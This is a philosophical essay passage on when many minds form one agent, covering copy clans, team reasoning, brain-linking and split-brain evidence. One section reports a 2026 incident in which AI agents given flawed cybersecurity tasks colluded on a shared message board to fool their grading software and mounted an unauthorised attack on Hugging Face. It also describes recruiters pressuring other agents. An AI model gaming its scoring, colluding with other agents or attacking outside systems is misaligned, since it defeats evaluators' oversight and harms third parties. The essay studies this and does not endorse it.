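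Rovane's criticism of voting is directly relevant to copies. People who vote the same way often have different reasons, so they are likely to vote differently later, and she doubts that adding rules can turn voting into reasoning. She contrasts genuine group agency with John Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose principles of justice without knowing who they will be in society. Each of them reasons alone and reaches the same conclusion, so each can treat her own reasoning as a sample of everyone's. Rovane thinks this barely qualifies as group agency.

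New copies in case B are in much the same position. If 1,000 of them separately arrive at the same reactor design, they agree without having reasoned together. They would become a group person only if they weighed one another's discoveries and doubts in a single deliberation. A project team in case A might do that, but the whole company probably would not, and Rovane says she isn't offering a realistic model of decisions in very large groups. The connections in case C would make it much easier to pool reasons, but they would not be enough, because two brains could exchange contradictory beliefs for years without any commitment to resolving them.

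### Predicting a group as one agent

List, Pettit and Rovane focus on how a group reasons. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) instead treats the group as a black box and counts it as one agent if we can predict its behaviour by viewing its joint actions as rational and goal-directed.

Their test compares two models. For case B, the detailed model might contain 1,000 engineers, each with her own information and aims, and the simple model a single agent that wants to finish the reactor. Now suppose the price of steel doubles. We can work out what all 1,000 engineers would do and then summarise the result as a decision by the clan. Or we can put the price change into the simple model and see what its one agent would decide. If the two routes give the same answer for every change we are considering, the simple model is a valid abstraction of the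 detailed one. In slightly simplified notation, the requirement is

P(τ(V) | y) = P(V* | ω(y))

where V stands for the variables in the detailed model, V* for those in the simple model, and y for an intervention, meaning a change imposed from outside. The function τ translates detailed outcomes into simple ones, and ω does the same for interventions. The two sides must match as probability distributions, so the simple model also has to get the chances right where outcomes are uncertain.

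Without a further condition, even a stone would satisfy this, because it behaves exactly like an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes, for which any behaviour is as good as any other. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour changes with its circumstances. They also prove that if the relevant parts of a system follow fixed policies that never respond to anything, the whole cannot be a non-trivial agent, provided the simple model represents the different situations its agent might face as distinct.

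Jørgensen and colleagues' first example is a learning program called an actor-critic system. The actor chooses actions, and the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor tries to get a high prediction from the critic, and the critic tries to predict accurately, so neither is trying to get the reward itself. Suppose one action earns a reward 80% of the time and another 30%. The critic learns these rates, and the actor picks the first action. If the programmers then raise the second action's rate to 90%, the critic revises its prediction and the actor switches. A single agent that wanted the reward would have made the same choices. They prove that this holds in general for a simple one-step version of the system, so a whole can pursue a goal that none of its parts pursues.

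Conversely, agents with the same interests may not act as one. In another of the paper's examples, two agents each choose 0 or 1 and receive the same payoff. Each gets 2 if both choose 1, 1 if both choose 0, and nothing if their choices differ. A single agent controlling both choices would always choose 1 for both. But if both agents are choosing 0, neither can do better by switching alone, so they may stay there. Whether they count as one agent depends on how they reason. If each correctly expects the other to adapt to her choice, both choose 1, and the single-agent model fits.

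### A simulated vote on pollution

Jørgensen and colleagues then used the test to compare voting systems. They simulated five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens, in which each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizens gain from their own country's pollution, though less and less as it rises, and suffer from the world total. For citizen i in country c, the payoff is

a·q − b·q² − d·Q²

where q is the country's pollution, Q is the world's, and a, b and d differ from citizen to citizen. The interventions lowered citizens' appetite for pollution, a, as a tax or a campaign might. The simple model replaced the 1,000 citizens with five agents, one per country, whose payoffs had the same form. A neural network learned how changes in the citizens' preferences should translate into changes in the countries' preferences, using 1,000 sets of interventions, and the researchers tested the model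 on 500 more.

They tried three ways of voting. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves system, citizens report their preferences, payments give them an incentive to report honestly, and the country chooses the level with the greatest total benefit to its citizens. Under median voting, the country adopts the middle vote. Under the random dictator system, it follows the preferences of one citizen picked at random. The table gives the average error in predicted pollution, summed over the five countries. The baseline is a forecast that ignores the interventions.

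| | Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | Median | Random dictator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the baseline | 1.254 | 1.248 | 4.645 |
| Error of the five-agent model | 0.062 | 0.142 | 5.077 |
| Reduction in error | 95.0% | 88.6% | −9.3% |

The population was the same throughout, so the differences come from the voting systems. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves result was bound to be good because adding up payoffs of the form a·q − b·q² − d·Q² across a country's citizens gives another payoff of the same form. Each country therefore behaves like one agent with the combined preferences. The remaining error of 0.062 comes from the network's imperfect learning.

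Median voting is more informative, because nothing guaranteed a good fit. Even so, the 88.6% figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The network receives every citizen's preferences as input and can assign each country any preference for pollution, and some assignment will reproduce any set of pollution levels. A network that predicted pollution directly, without modeling countries as agents, might have done just as well. Jørgensen and colleagues compare their model only with the baseline, and present the simulation as a proof of concept.

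The failure under random dictatorship comes from a lack of constancy, which Pettit requires of a group agent along with unity. Once chance has picked the dictators, each country is unified because it acts on one person's preferences. But the next draw may produce a different dictator with different preferences, so we can predict little about what a country will do from what its population wants.

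A company would have the same defect if its policy depended on which manager happened to be on duty. A new copy clan would avoid this defect because its engineers would all decide in much the same way, so it would matter little which one was picked at random. Similarity between members can therefore partly substitute for a good decision procedure, but only until the copies diverge.

The test leaves out much that the other accounts include, such as whether anyone in the group reconciles its judgments and whether the group can answer for what it has done. Passing the test also wouldn't settle whether the group has experiences or whether its agency gives it moral status. Jørgensen and colleagues themselves say that rational, goal-driven behaviour may not be all there is to agency.

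Whether a group counts as a single agent also depends on which interventions we include. If all 1,000 copies in case B receive the same news, a model of one engineer will predict their behavior very well, but it will fail if only one copy receives the news and doesn't tell the others. Doubrovinski's test was built to detect this difference. A densely connected group in case C might behave as one agent under a much wider range of changes. The company in case A falls somewhere in between. It may respond to a rise in the price of steel much as a single buyer would, but if a rival secretly offers its chief designer a job, we will predict what happens next much better by thinking about the designer.

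## Do shared goals make many minds one agent?

We tell agents apart partly by what they are trying to achieve, so shared goals are one reason to count a group of minds, such as a thousand fresh copies of one engineer, as a single agent. But shared goals are not enough, because two minds can want exactly the same outcome and still fail to bring it about. Copies that seem to want the same outcome also sometimes don't.

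### Hi-Lo

In Jørgensen and colleagues' example, two agents share every payoff and still get stuck on the worse option. This is a version of the game Hi-Lo. Suppose two copies, Ada and Bea, work on two halves of a pipe in separate buildings. Each must choose a coupling without talking to the other. Two high-grade couplings work best, two low-grade ones work less well, and a mixed pair doesn't fit. Each cell lists Ada's payoff first, then Bea's.

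| | Bea: high | Bea: low |
|---|---|---|
| Ada: high | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Ada: low | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

It seems obvious that both should choose high, and in experiments the overwhelming majority of people do. But standard game theory cannot derive this, as Gold and Sugden (2007) point out in *Theories of Team Agency*. Under the theory, Ada should choose whatever has the best expected result, given what she believes Bea will do. If she thinks Bea will choose high with probability p, high is worth 2p to her and low is worth 1 − p, so she should choose high if p is above one third. However, the theory does not determine p. Ada knows that Bea is rational and has the same goal, but Bea will choose high only if she thinks Ada is likely enough to do so. That depends on what Bea thinks Ada expects of her, and so on without end. If each expected the other to choose low, both would choose low and their expectations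 would be correct.

Copies can solve this problem in a way that strangers can't. If Ada is confident that Bea reasons exactly as she does, she can expect their choices to match, and matching on high is better than matching on low. (Some decision theorists would object that Ada's choice does not cause Bea's.) But the similarity this solution relies on can also make coordination harder. If 1,000 identical copies face 1,000 different jobs, and nothing distinguishes one copy's situation from another's, they will all reason the same way and choose the same job. If each picks a job at random instead, an average of about 368 jobs will be left undone, even though every copy wants every job done.

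### Reasoning as a team

The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden proposed that people solve Hi-Lo by asking "What should we do?" in place of "What should I do?" Each player works out which combination of actions would be best for the group and then does her part in it. In Gold and Sugden's version, Ada reasons from four premises:

1. She is a member of the group made up of Ada and Bea.
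2. It is common knowledge in the group that each member identifies with it, meaning that she thinks of it as a single unit pursuing a single objective.
3. It is common knowledge that each member wants to achieve that objective as fully as possible.
4. It is common knowledge that one combination of actions, high and high, achieves it better than any other.

Ada concludes that she should choose high. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The shared goal appears only in the third premise. Without the second premise, Ada again has to guess what Bea will do.

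Gold and Sugden show the difference by starting from a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both get 8 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets 10 and the other gets nothing. A selfish player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so two selfish players end up with 6 each. Now suppose that both players become unselfish and care only about the average of their two payoffs:

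| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 8, 8 | 5, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 5 | 6, 6 |

The result is another game like Hi-Lo. The players' goals no longer conflict, but if each expects the other to defect, each still does best by defecting. So two agents with a common goal become one agent only if they also start treating the pair as the thing that acts.

Theorists disagree about how that happens. Bacharach thought that it depends on how a situation strikes people, much as the same drawing can look like a duck or a rabbit. Suppose each player independently has a probability w of seeing the game as "our" problem, and otherwise acts selfishly and defects. If players who see it as "our" problem cooperate, the expected average payoff is

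8w² + 5 × 2w(1 − w) + 6(1 − w)² = 6 − 2w + 4w²

This exceeds 6, the amount they could get by defecting, only if w is above one half. So even someone who reasons for the team should defect if the other player probably won't reason that way.

Sugden compares team reasoning to a treaty that comes into force once enough countries have ratified it. A person can commit to reasoning this way, but the commitment requires her to act only when she has reason to believe others have made it too. The philosopher Susan Hurley thought we can choose more actively, by asking which possible unit of agency ought to act and then helping to form it.

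Matching plans are not enough either. Suppose two people overfish the same waters, each because she expects the other to do so. Their intentions fit together and their beliefs about each other are true, but they are not working together to exhaust the fish. In *Collective Intentions and Team Agency*, Gold and Sugden (2007) argue that philosophers who study joint action have had trouble excluding such cases because they look for something special in the intentions. Gold and Sugden argue instead that an intention is collective because of the reasoning that produced it. If they are right, seeing 1,000 copies work on the same reactor would not be enough to tell whether they were acting as a team.

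People also do not become a lasting agent by reasoning as a team once. Ada and Bea may act as a unit when they choose a coupling but have no way of deciding anything else together, like the passers-by who lift a car off a cyclist.

### What divides a team

Economists had studied groups with a single goal long before this. In *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, Marschak (1955) began with a form of organisation he considered particularly simple, which he called a team. Radner (2018), who developed the theory with him, defines a team as decision-makers who share interests and beliefs but control different things and may act on different information. No member has a reason to lie or shirk. The theory covers who should control what, who should know what, and how each member should act on what she learns.

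Suppose Ada reads a reactor's thermometer while Bea, in another building, controls the coolant valve. The reactor is hot half the time. The clan gains 10 if the valve is open when the reactor is hot or closed when it is cool, and nothing otherwise. If Ada can't send a message, Bea can do no better than guess, and the clan gains 5 on average. If Ada can send a message, but sending it reduces the gain by 1, the clan gains 9. A single engineer with both the thermometer and the valve would gain 10, so Ada and Bea do worse than she would even though they agree about everything they want.

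That shortfall alone does not stop a team from being one agent, since people also fail to use information that is somewhere in their heads. But the theory is about which rules would be best for the whole team, as if one planner were choosing for everybody, and Hi-Lo is difficult because there is no such planner. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply to Shulman's paper on superorganisms, Hanson observes that minds whose values match perfectly can still coordinate badly.

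A clan has an unusual opportunity to plan, because the engineer can settle on rules before anyone copies her. She might decide to choose the high-grade part whenever she is in doubt, and to take the job whose number matches her copy number. Every copy would remember these rules and know that the others did too. That would solve the coupling problem and the problem of 1,000 jobs, but it would not help in situations she hadn't foreseen.

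### Wanting "my own survival"

The examples so far assume that the copies want the same outcome. Suppose instead that Ada and Bea each want "my own survival", and that next month there will be enough hardware for only one of them. Someone who compared their files might find no difference between their motives, but each wants a different outcome, the one in which she herself survives.

One way to check whether two copies, Ada and Bea, share a goal is to replace every "I" and "my" in it with a name. "The reactor is finished" stays the same for both, but "my survival" becomes "Ada's survival" for one and "Bea's survival" for the other. The result depends on what a copy means by survival. If Ada would be content for anyone with her memories to survive, Bea's survival may suit her just as well as her own.

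A reader commenting on Hanson's post argues that emulations who all put the group's needs above their own lives could form a superorganism even if they differed about everything else. In the reader's view, they would gain little from a shared belief that the individual is paramount.

Copying can even create conflict out of one person's consistent wishes. Shulman considers someone who cares about her own future selves but not about other copies made from the same original. If she makes two copies, she cares equally about both, since both will be her future selves. But each copy inherits her attitude, so each cares about her own future and not the other's. Exact copies would therefore not reliably pursue what the original wanted when she made them, so she would want to train them to care about each other.

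### Drift and reversion

Copies who begin with the same aim for the reactor may come to want different things as their experiences differ. Operators could keep new copies alike by making them all from one saved state. They could first test that state by putting copies through staged situations and inspecting their software, then make any number of copies with the same motives. Shulman adds that copies could consent to deletion after a limited time, before their values diverged.

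This can make a clan lose much of what its members learn. If it takes ten days to understand a reactor's plumbing and the clan reverts everyone after a week, nobody will understand the plumbing. Shulman suggests saving a new state once a copy has learned what a task requires, and making later copies from that. But the new state would include any other changes the copy went through in those ten days, so the operators would have to test her values again. Hanson doubts that values separate neatly from the rest of a large mind, and thinks that finding and removing differences in values could be expensive.

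Hanson also points out that there may be no easy way to merge what different copies have learned. If one copy masters plumbing and another masters electronics, the clan can keep both versions and risk their drifting apart. Or it can use a single version that is average at both, which he expects would greatly reduce innovation.

Written notes would help, since a fresh copy could read in an hour what her predecessor took a week to find out. But they would not pass on every skill, and a copy who had come to doubt the project could use them to explain her reasons to the next one.

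Sometimes the purpose of resetting emulations would be to make them forget. Shulman imagines two countries that distrust each other but let each other's emulations inspect their territory. If the inspectors were regularly reset to a saved state, neither country would need to fear that the other would use what the inspectors had seen to plan an attack.

### A message board in July 2026

Emulations do not exist, but copies of software agents do, and in July 2026 many of them began working together when they were supposed to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the episode. Two investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, worked with one from Redwood Research. On 8 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, based on several different language models, to test their cybersecurity skills. Some tasks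 were impossible by mistake. Agents working on these looked for other ways to get a passing score, and found that they could leave messages for one another. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had put more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board. About 700 had joined a common project, an unauthorised attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

The agents began with similar goals, but each was trying to get only its own task marked as a success. A general way of fooling the marking software would have helped them all, which gave them a reason to work together.

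They soon divided the work. The agent that started the main board handed a dossier to a later arrival, which became a major coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. Agents that took on these assignments often delegated parts of them to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found that 9 had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Agents used labels such as HOLD, VETO, owner and STOP to avoid interfering with one another's work on shared resources. The labels did not always prevent clashes, and coordination sometimes broke down into open conflict.

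Some agents also gathered information for the rest at the risk of failing their own tasks. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. This resembles the self-sacrifice that defines a superorganism, but the sacrifice may have been small. In one message, a recruiter argued that the other agent had already spoiled its chances and so had nothing to lose. METR also reports that agents joined the common project partly because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

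*The Hermon Moment* (Grinbaum, 2026), a philosophical paper on the case, describes an agent that had promised to take part in one of these risky experiments. The agent wrote "We should obey collective" in its reasoning and then asked for a delay. After another agent reminded it of its commitment, it decided to take part. That looks like reasoning about what "we" should do, though Grinbaum warns that such text records an agent's stated reasons and may not reveal what caused its behaviour.

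Grinbaum calls the social order that formed through these messages "the Board". It outlasted individual agents, contained distinct roles, and gave agents who arrived later new reasons to act. Markets and queues similarly constrain the people whose actions make them up. But Grinbaum thinks the Board fell short of being a corporate agent because its membership kept changing, its boundaries were porous, and it had no unified procedure for making decisions.

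This seems right by Pettit's standard, which requires a group to reconcile its judgments continually. The board stored a lot of information, and its users pursued recognisable aims, but they had no procedure for settling what they jointly believed when their messages conflicted. The board did provide some continuity. As METR notes, resetting an agent would have restored its memory to an earlier state but left its messages on the board, so the group could keep information that the agent had lost.

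Jørgensen and colleagues propose testing whether we can predict a group by treating it as one rational agent. This test gives a less clear result. On 11 July, hundreds of agents left other projects to join a line of work that had begun to look promising, much as a single agent might change its plan. But nobody has checked a single-agent model against the records, and agents that each considered only their own advantage might have moved the same way. By the next morning, the runs of all the central coordinators METR identified in the attack had ended. Activity then fell sharply, partly because the attack had produced little that helped with the scoring.

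The evidence also has limits. METR's investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They could not determine how much of the coordination helped the agents being studied and how much distracted them. Journalists soon wrote of a "hive mind", and Grinbaum notes that such phrases easily make thousands of separate acts seem like the act of one protagonist.

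Large numbers of agents with a place to post messages do not reliably coordinate even this much. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) posted tasks on MoltBook, a social network with more than two million AI agents, from accounts that looked like any other agent's. The tasks ranged from very hard exam questions to counting in sequence. Collectively, the agents did much worse on the exam questions than a single leading model and often failed at the counting, mainly because most posts received no reply. When agents did respond to a task that required them to combine scattered information, they often got it right. MoltBook's agents had no common problem to solve, which may help to explain why they interacted so little, although they differed from the earlier group in other ways too.

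### Agency without shared goals

A group whose members share a goal can still fail to be an agent, so shared goals are not sufficient. They may not be necessary either, since the company in case A seems to be an agent without them. One employee works to pay her mortgage and another because she likes bridges, and perhaps only a few care whether the company prospers. In Pettit's worker-owned company, the group gives up a pay rise even though every worker opposed it. Hanson argues that property rights, contracts and trade would secure most of the benefits Shulman expects from shared values. Emulations could even agree, before they are created, to the terms on which their lives would end.

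Human groups probably need their members to accept the group's procedures to some extent. If none of Pettit's workers accepted the result of the votes, their company would have no intention to give up the pay rise. One could call this acceptance a shared goal, but it is much less than sharing the group's goals, and people can accept a procedure for quite different reasons. Some systems don't need even this acceptance. Neither part of the actor-critic program pursues the reward, though the whole program does.

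Shared goals are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for group agency, but they make it easier to maintain. A rival firm can lure away a company's chief designer by offering her more money. It would have much less to offer a copy who wanted only to see the reactor finished, and the copy's colleagues would have less reason to watch her or vote strategically against her.

A superorganism in Shulman's sense has shared aims by definition, but it could still fail to be a single agent. For example, 1,000 copies could all be ready to die for the reactor while each was building it to a different plan.

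## How much communication would merge several minds into one?

To communicate more, a clan whose 1,000 members are each building a different reactor could hold more meetings or, if the members were emulations, connect their brains. In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) use "coalescence" to mean the joining of two or more minds by connections like those inside a single brain. In its fullest form, whatever one mind can consciously recall becomes available to the others, and their separate streams of thought may become one. In a light form, the minds stay separate and only occasionally exchange information. Case C, the 1,000 emulations with direct connections, covers this whole range.

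Sotala and Valpola give an example of what such connections could do that messages can't. Suppose a problem in economics has the same structure as one in physics, but only someone who knows both fields deeply would notice. An economist and a physicist could explain their subjects to each other, but they would first have to suspect it was worth the time. If their minds had coalesced, they could notice the similarity without looking for it.

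### Three routes

The two hemispheres of an ordinary brain can work separately, but the corpus callosum connects them with 200 to 250 million axons, the fibres along which neurons send their signals. From this, Sotala and Valpola estimate that merging two brains would take a similar order of magnitude of connections, probably at least millions.

The most direct way to merge two minds would be to run artificial connections between their biological brains. In 2012 the technology was far from adequate. One person had controlled a robotic hand through 96 electrodes, and cochlear implants allowed deaf people to understand speech with 16 to 22. The first implant Neuralink placed in a person, in January 2024, has 1,024 electrodes. Even a link with only a few million would have thousands of times more. Sotala and Valpola expect a direct link to produce a single conscious process with access to the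 knowledge in both brains. If the link were later cut, there would probably be two minds again, without access to each other's knowledge.

Sotala and Valpola prefer a second route, which uses an exocortex. This is a prosthetic extension that would work with the brain as closely as the brain's own parts work with each other. Two people would each get used to an exocortex and then connect the devices. Sotala and Valpola think a biological brain can support only one conscious focus of attention, because the activity behind two trains of thought would interfere with each other. An exocortex might keep the two sets of activity apart while letting both add to the same store of memories. As its owner's brain aged, the exocortex might also gradually take over the brain's work, until the person existed only in the device.

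This proposal assumes that most of the cortex runs variations of one learning procedure, which engineers could copy. In support, Sotala and Valpola cite experiments in which surgeons redirected visual axons to the auditory cortex of young animals, and the auditory cortex developed visual representations. These experiments show that the cortex can adapt to different inputs, but they are weaker evidence that it could share its processing with a machine or a second brain. Sotala and Valpola acknowledge that they pass over many details that only experiments could settle.

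The third route is to upload people first and link their emulations afterwards. If one computer ran two emulations, a connection between neurons in different brains might not differ in any important way from a connection within one brain. Linking them also wouldn't require surgery to implant millions of wires. The emulations in case C would have been linked this way.

### How two brains could come to share one focus

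Sotala and Valpola's account of attention relies on a theory called biased competition. Each area of the cortex can represent several things, which compete with one another. Signals from other areas support some of these more than others, and the one with the most support wins. Each area also sends its result to the rest, so most areas come to represent the same object or event at any moment, without any central part choosing it.

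Suppose Ada's brain is linked to Bea's. Ada is looking at a valve and a pressure gauge, and her visual areas could settle on either. Bea has just heard an alarm about the gauge. If signals from Bea's brain can tip the competition in Ada's towards the gauge, both brains settle on it. On another occasion, Ada's brain might tip the competition in Bea's. Sotala and Valpola's condition for integration is that each side has enough connections to tip the competition in the other. A few million well-placed connections might meet this condition when a billion badly placed ones might not, so it is more useful than a count of axons.

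The theory also suggests what weaker links would do. A very faint picture activates some visual areas without affecting their neighbours, and the viewer denies having seen anything. A stronger one affects neighbouring areas, and she can report it if asked immediately, but otherwise forgets it. Only activity that spreads across the cortex leaves a lasting memory. By analogy, a weak link might let Bea's brain influence Ada's thoughts without Ada noticing, and a stronger one might give Ada impressions that she soon forgot.

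A new link would not work right away, because a cortical area has to learn what signals from elsewhere mean by finding out what they predict about its own inputs. Signals from a stranger's brain would at first predict nothing. Sotala and Valpola expect a brain and an exocortex to need at least days, and more likely months or years, to grow together. They suggest that people could learn a standard interface once and then use it with anybody, as strangers use a common language.

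Copies of the same mind may be easier to connect, because every neuron in one fresh copy has a counterpart in the other. An operator would know which neurons to connect, and a signal would initially mean much the same thing at both ends. The match would get worse as the copies' experiences diverged. Emulations could also get through the learning period quickly, because a year at 1,000 times human speed takes less than nine hours.

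### Estimating the bandwidth

Speech is a natural baseline because it is how most minds exchange thoughts now. Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019) found in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* that human languages convey about 39 bits per second on average. According to CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, the 17 languages in the study carry between 5 and 8 bits per syllable. People who speak the denser languages produce fewer syllables per second, so the rates are nearly equal.

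We can only roughly estimate how much information the corpus callosum carries. If 200 million axons each fire 1 to 10 times a second, they produce 200 million to 2 billion spikes a second. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* gives a figure of about 2 bits per spike, which would mean 400 million to 4 billion bits per second, or 10 million to 100 million times the rate of speech.

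This figure is probably too high, because many axons carry overlapping signals. *The restless brain* estimates that the optic nerve carries about a million bits per second from the retina through about a million axons, or roughly 1 bit per axon per second. At that rate, 200 million axons would carry 200 million bits per second, still about 5 million times as much as speech.

Experiments that connect living human brains have achieved far lower rates. In 2014 Carles Grau and colleagues sent the words "hola" and "ciao" from a person in India to people in France. Electrodes on the sender's scalp recorded brain activity as he imagined movements, and a computer turned the signals into ones and zeros. Magnetic pulses to the receivers' visual cortex made them see a flash for one value and no flash for the other. The system carried about 2 bits a minute. In a 2019 experiment called BrainNet, two people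 watched a game like Tetris and used a similar system to tell a third, who couldn't see where the block would land, whether to rotate it. Five groups of three got about 81% of the trials right, but each sender could transmit only a yes or a no at a time.

| Channel | Approximate bits per second |
|---|---|
| Words sent between brains in 2014 | 0.03 |
| Speech | 39 |
| One optic nerve | 1 million |
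| Corpus callosum (estimate) | 200 million to 4 billion |

Link capacity would not be a serious obstacle to merging two emulations. If they ran at 1,000 times human speed, a link equivalent to the corpus callosum would carry between 200 billion and 4 trillion bits per second, which a handful of today's fastest data-centre cables could handle. Larger groups are harder to connect. A thousand minds form 499,500 pairs, and giving each pair its own corpus callosum would take about 100 trillion connections, roughly the number of synapses in a human brain. Connecting all 1,000 to one shared exocortex would need only 1,000 large links, but the exocortex would have to combine everything they sent.

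### How large a merged mind could be

Signals between the parts of a mind also have to arrive in time. Suppose a signal takes 10 to 30 milliseconds to cross from one hemisphere to the other, although the actual delay varies. *Network causality, axonal computations, and Poffenberger* explains that the delay can be calculated from an axon's diameter and length, and that thick axons from the motor areas conduct faster than thin ones from the temporal lobe. *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* reports that conduction times differ considerably even between axons that connect the same two regions. So a brain evidently copes with some variation in timing.

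Light travels 3,000 to 9,000 kilometres in 10 to 30 milliseconds, so a merged mind running at ordinary human speed could stretch across a continent. For an emulation running 1,000 times faster, the equivalent delay is 10 to 30 microseconds, in which light travels 3 to 9 kilometres. Light in glass fibre is about a third slower, which reduces the distance to between 2 and 6 kilometres, and switching delays would reduce it further, so a merged mind at this speed would have to fit inside a town. At a million times human speed, the fastest that Hanson considers, it would have to fit into a space 3 to 9 metres across.

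These are not sharp limits. If biased competition is right, a longer delay would let each brain settle on something before the other's signals arrived. Ada would already be thinking about the valve when Bea's support for the gauge reached her. The two could avoid this by thinking more slowly, or they could remain two minds that send each other unusually rich messages.

Case B, the copy clan that works by exchanging messages, has no such constraint. Two engineers 6,000 kilometres apart who run at 1,000 times human speed would experience a wait of at least 20 seconds for a message to arrive. People have worked on joint projects using much slower mail. But a mind whose halves took 20 seconds to influence each other would hardly have a single focus of attention.

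### Would a wide link carry more thought?

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, collected measurements of how fast people type, memorise digits, solve Rubik's cubes and perform other tasks. The results cluster around 10 bits per second, although the senses gather about a billion. The calculation counts only differences that matter to the task, such as which key a typist presses, but not how hard. Caltech's *Thinking Slowly* concludes that brains would communicate through a neural interface at the same 10 bits per second. If so, two people linked by millions of channels would converse no faster than they could by telephone.

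Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains why extra channels might add so little. An interface may record an enormous number of signals, and a computer may decode many brain states from them, but a person can select and confirm only a few as things she wants to express. For example, a word can become active in her language areas while it is still one of several candidates. If a device transmitted that word, it would attribute to her something she had not said. Jiang also cautions that the measurements come from people using ordinary bodies and tools, so they don't show whether a faster stream of thought exists inside.

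This is a good argument about conversation, but coalescence works differently. Ada's left hemisphere does not choose what to tell her right hemisphere and then approve the wording. If Ada had to confirm everything that went to Bea, they would remain two people no matter how many channels connected them. They would begin to merge when signals passed between them without anyone's approval.

The limit could still apply to what a merged mind did. Two engineers working separately can make twice as many decisions as one. If they merged and had a single focus of attention, they might make only as many as one person, though each decision could draw on what both of them knew. A merged group of 1,000 would lose far more. This is a strong reason to prefer the kind of coalescence in which several trains of thought share one memory, if that is possible.

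### Split brains

Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, which links the two halves of the brain, and these patients provide the best evidence of what happens when that link is lost. Each hemisphere receives visual signals from the opposite side of space and mainly controls the opposite hand, and in most people only the left hemisphere can produce speech. Fernandez (2025), in *New findings in split-brain science*, describes what happens when a patient holds a comb in his left hand with his eyes closed. He cannot say what it is, but if asked to use it, he runs it through his hair.

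Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga began this research in the 1960s, and such results led to the view that the operation leaves two minds in one head. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) describes a patient called Joe who saw the word "Texas" on his left side and drew a cowboy hat with his left hand, but could not explain why. In another test, his right hemisphere saw a digit and his left hemisphere tried to guess it aloud. His left hand pointed up or down to show whether the next guess should be higher or lower, until he said the right number.

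Outside the laboratory, split-brain patients behave much like anyone else and report feeling unchanged. Yair Pinto and colleagues argued in 2017 that this is because control of action stays unified even though perception is divided. *Visual integration across fixation* (Pinto, Villa and colleagues, 2023) summarises that work, in which two patients responded to many kinds of picture with the left hand, the right hand or speech. The patients could not match two pictures shown on opposite sides of the visual field, but for a single picture, it made no difference how they responded.

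Volz and Gazzaniga (2018) offered another explanation, cross-cueing. One hemisphere might signal the other through a slight movement of the eyes or face, much as Joe's left hand helped him name the digit. Pinto and colleagues reply that such a cue carries about 1 bit, and that most of their tasks needed more. But a few cues in succession can carry several bits, and four yes-or-no answers are enough to identify any digit.

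In the 2023 study, a patient known as DDC saw two shapes for about an eighth of a second and said whether they matched. When the shapes were on opposite sides, he did no better than chance, yet he was highly confident on 52% of those trials, compared with 21% when both shapes were on one side. In a second experiment, the stimuli appeared one after the other, and he could combine information from the two sides. Pinto and colleagues suggest that the operation destroyed a fast, automatic route between the hemispheres and left a slow, deliberate one.

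A 2020 review by de Haan and colleagues, who come from both sides of the dispute, concluded that the evidence could not settle whether split-brain patients have one mind or two. Newer results favour two. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* reports on a new group of adults tested one to six years after surgery. Those with a complete cut did well when one hemisphere could handle the whole task and badly when the task required both. At the Cognitive Neuroscience Society session *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026), Michael Miller reported giving some of these patients a version of Pinto's 2017 task and finding no sign of unified control. In the same session, Edward de Haan defended the earlier finding with evidence from two other patients. The conflicting results may reflect real differences between patients, who vary in which smaller connections survive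 and how they learn to use them.

One patient in the new group kept about a centimetre of fibres in the splenium, the rear part of the corpus callosum, because his surgeon stopped cutting when an artery was becoming congested. Miller's team expected some loss of coordination between his hemispheres and found none. Santander, Bekir and colleagues report in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* that brain activity remained widely synchronised across the hemispheres in patients with partial cuts, while complete cuts severely disrupted this synchrony.

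If the corpus callosum is about 8 centimetres long and its fibres are evenly spread, that remaining centimetre contains about 30 million axons. This is compatible with Sotala and Valpola's estimate of "at least millions", and suggests that a merged mind could work with far fewer connections than a normal brain has. But the patient's hemispheres had grown up together and had six years after the operation to develop new routes, so merging two strangers' brains might take many more connections than keeping his mind unified did.

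Nobody knows whether there is a critical number of axons. Christof Koch argues that integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness, implies that at some point in the operation, cutting a few more axons turns one mind into two. The results from the new patients are consistent with this but can't show it, because the researchers compared people with a centimetre of fibres left to people with none.

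### The Hogan twins

Krista and Tatiana Hogan, born in British Columbia in 2006, are probably the closest human case to two people with directly linked brains. They are joined at the head, and a bridge of tissue connects their thalami, structures deep in the brain that relay most sensory signals to the cortex. Susan Dominus reported in the *New York Times Magazine* in 2011 that in one early test, their neurosurgeon covered Krista's eyes and flashed a light into Tatiana's, and electrodes on Krista's scalp detected a strong response. Their family says that they can also move some of each other's limbs and communicate silently.

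Most of this evidence comes from relatives, doctors and journalists, and controlled experiments might give a less dramatic picture. But if the reports are roughly right, two minds can share sensations without becoming one. Krista likes ketchup but Tatiana doesn't. Tatiana once tried to scrape the taste off her own tongue while Krista was eating ketchup, so the taste apparently reached both girls.

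### What the connections have to achieve

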